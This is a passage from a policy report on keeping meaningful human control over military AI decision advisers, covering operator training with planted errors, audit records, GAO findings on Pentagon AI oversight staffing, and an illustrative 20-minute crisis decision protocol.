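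An enemy could exploit expiry. If an adviser shuts down whenever it loses contact with headquarters, jamming the radio link will switch it off, possibly when a small staff needs it most. A sensible compromise is for the adviser to lose its permission to act but keep answering questions.

### Training, records and oversight offices

CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance when and where their forces may use an AI decision-support system. It also recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination and that units renew their certification regularly. An officer in each unit would report AI failures and users' mistakes, much as units already report safety mishaps. These measures give a leader some understanding of the AI before a crisis, as the tracing condition of meaningful human control requires. They need repeating whenever the supplier replaces the model,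 because passing an examination on the old version may be little evidence that an operator understands the new one.

Training should include planted errors like those in Skitka's and Rastogi's experiments. A headquarters could use them in exercises to measure how much commanders and ministers, as well as operators, rely on AI. The measurement would be imprecise, but better than none. If a commander caught 15 of 20 planted errors, her true rate of catching such errors would probably lie between 51% and 91%.

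Some of the planted errors should be omissions. A wrong fact on the screen tests only whether people can spot errors in what they are shown, so instructors could also remove the best plan from the list and see whether anyone asks for it. Trainees who know that instructors may have planted errors look harder for them than they would in their normal work, and this is hard to prevent. Instructors should therefore also count how often trainees reject good plans, or they may end up rewarding simple distrust.

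Planted errors also make records of refusals easier to interpret. Suppose instructors plant errors in ten of the 100 plans a commander reviews in an exercise. If she refuses 12 plans, including seven of the spoiled ones, she has caught 70% of the errors and turned down five of the other 90 plans. Nobody can work this out from the refusal rate in a real operation. The House defence bill's provision on AI advice would require audit records. To be useful, those records would need to show how long each person spent on a plan, what else they consulted and what they refused.

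Officers may start working to make their records look good. If inspectors look for reviews longer than a minute, some officers will open a file, leave it open for just over a minute and approve it without reviewing it. Rewards can do more harm, and Talbert warns that no interface can protect officers' judgement if using that judgement hurts their careers. A headquarters should not reward officers or software for the share of plans that people approve.

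Someone has to check that these safeguards are carried out. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon oversees responsible use of AI. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

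The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI that February, or 126 for each of the three people in post. The division doesn't have to inspect them all, because the military services and defence agencies carry out most of the plan. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. For four of the projects, the respondents said that no requirements matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and for three they weren't sure that anyone would continuously monitor the output. Ten selected projects can't show how common these gaps are among the 378.

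GAO recommends that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and define the council's duties and how often it meets. Filling the posts might not be enough, because the division is also supposed to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust in it. An official who reports that commanders approve plans too quickly could be working against that goal. In August 2025 the Pentagon also moved the AI chief's office, which includes the division, under the head of research and engineering. The office had reported to the deputy secretary of defense, so the people who oversee AI are now further from the leaders who use its advice.

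### An illustration: 20 minutes to decide

The following protocol is an untested illustration. It uses Farnell's exclusion zone. A tanker from a prime minister's country has lost power just inside the zone, and the adversary's patrol boats will reach it in 45 minutes. The nearest friendly frigate needs 25 minutes to get there, so the prime minister has 20 minutes to decide whether to send it. Her AI adviser has been following the crisis since the previous day and can produce plans at once.

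| Minutes | What people do | What the AI adviser may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The duty officer states the decision and what sets the deadline | Search, simulate and draft, but send nothing |
| 1–3 | The prime minister states her aim, the escalation she would accept and her first view | Keep its plans off her screen |
| 3–5 | She reads three plans and the reasons for rejecting others | Show at most 450 words, including its main uncertainties |
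| 5–11 | Three officials each check one plan, using sources outside the system | Answer the officials' questions |
| 11–14 | An official and a second AI argue against the plan she favours | Correct factual errors only |
| 14–18 | She weighs the plans with her ministers | Interrupt only if a new fact rules out a plan |
| 18–19 | She announces her choice and gives the reason in one sentence | Record both |
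| 19–20 | The head of the navy reads the order back, and she confirms or cancels it | Send the order only after she confirms it |

The procedure works only because the officials check the three plans in parallel. If one person checked them in turn, at six minutes each, the whole process would take 32 minutes. The officials should look for the claim in each plan that would change the decision if it were false. One could ask the frigate's captain where the ship's own radar shows the patrol boats. Another could call the tanker's crew by satellite phone to ask whether they can restart the engine, and the third could ask the embassy whether the adversary would allow a tug through.

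No official can check in six minutes whether the patrol boats would fire on the frigate. If the adviser puts the risk at 10%, the prime minister should treat that as an opinion and ask what would happen under each plan if it were wrong. She also needs to say by the third minute what the navy should do if she hasn't decided in time. That default would normally be to keep the frigate outside the zone, since entering is harder to reverse, although the tanker's crew might lose their freedom as a result.

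The adviser can't move the frigate while the prime minister deliberates. An early start would save time, but the adversary would see the ship turn and might send more boats. The prime minister could order the move herself in the first minute if she thought the time saved was worth that risk. If she does send the frigate, her order can require the captain to call again before crossing the boundary. If the ship took 15 minutes to get there, she would have another 15 minutes to learn something new and recall the ship.

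With only eight minutes, the staff would have to shorten the protocol. They could show her two plans, check only the most important claim in each and drop the formal opposition. They should keep her statement of aims and her spoken reason, because these take three minutes together and nobody else can do them for her.

The team would need to practise this several times a year, with the real prime minister taking part. In one rehearsal, the instructors could give the AI adviser an hour-old position for the patrol boats. If the official responsible for checking the position asks the adviser instead of the frigate's captain, the team will probably choose a plan that gets help to the tanker too late, and they will discover the mistake in an exercise rather than in a real crisis.
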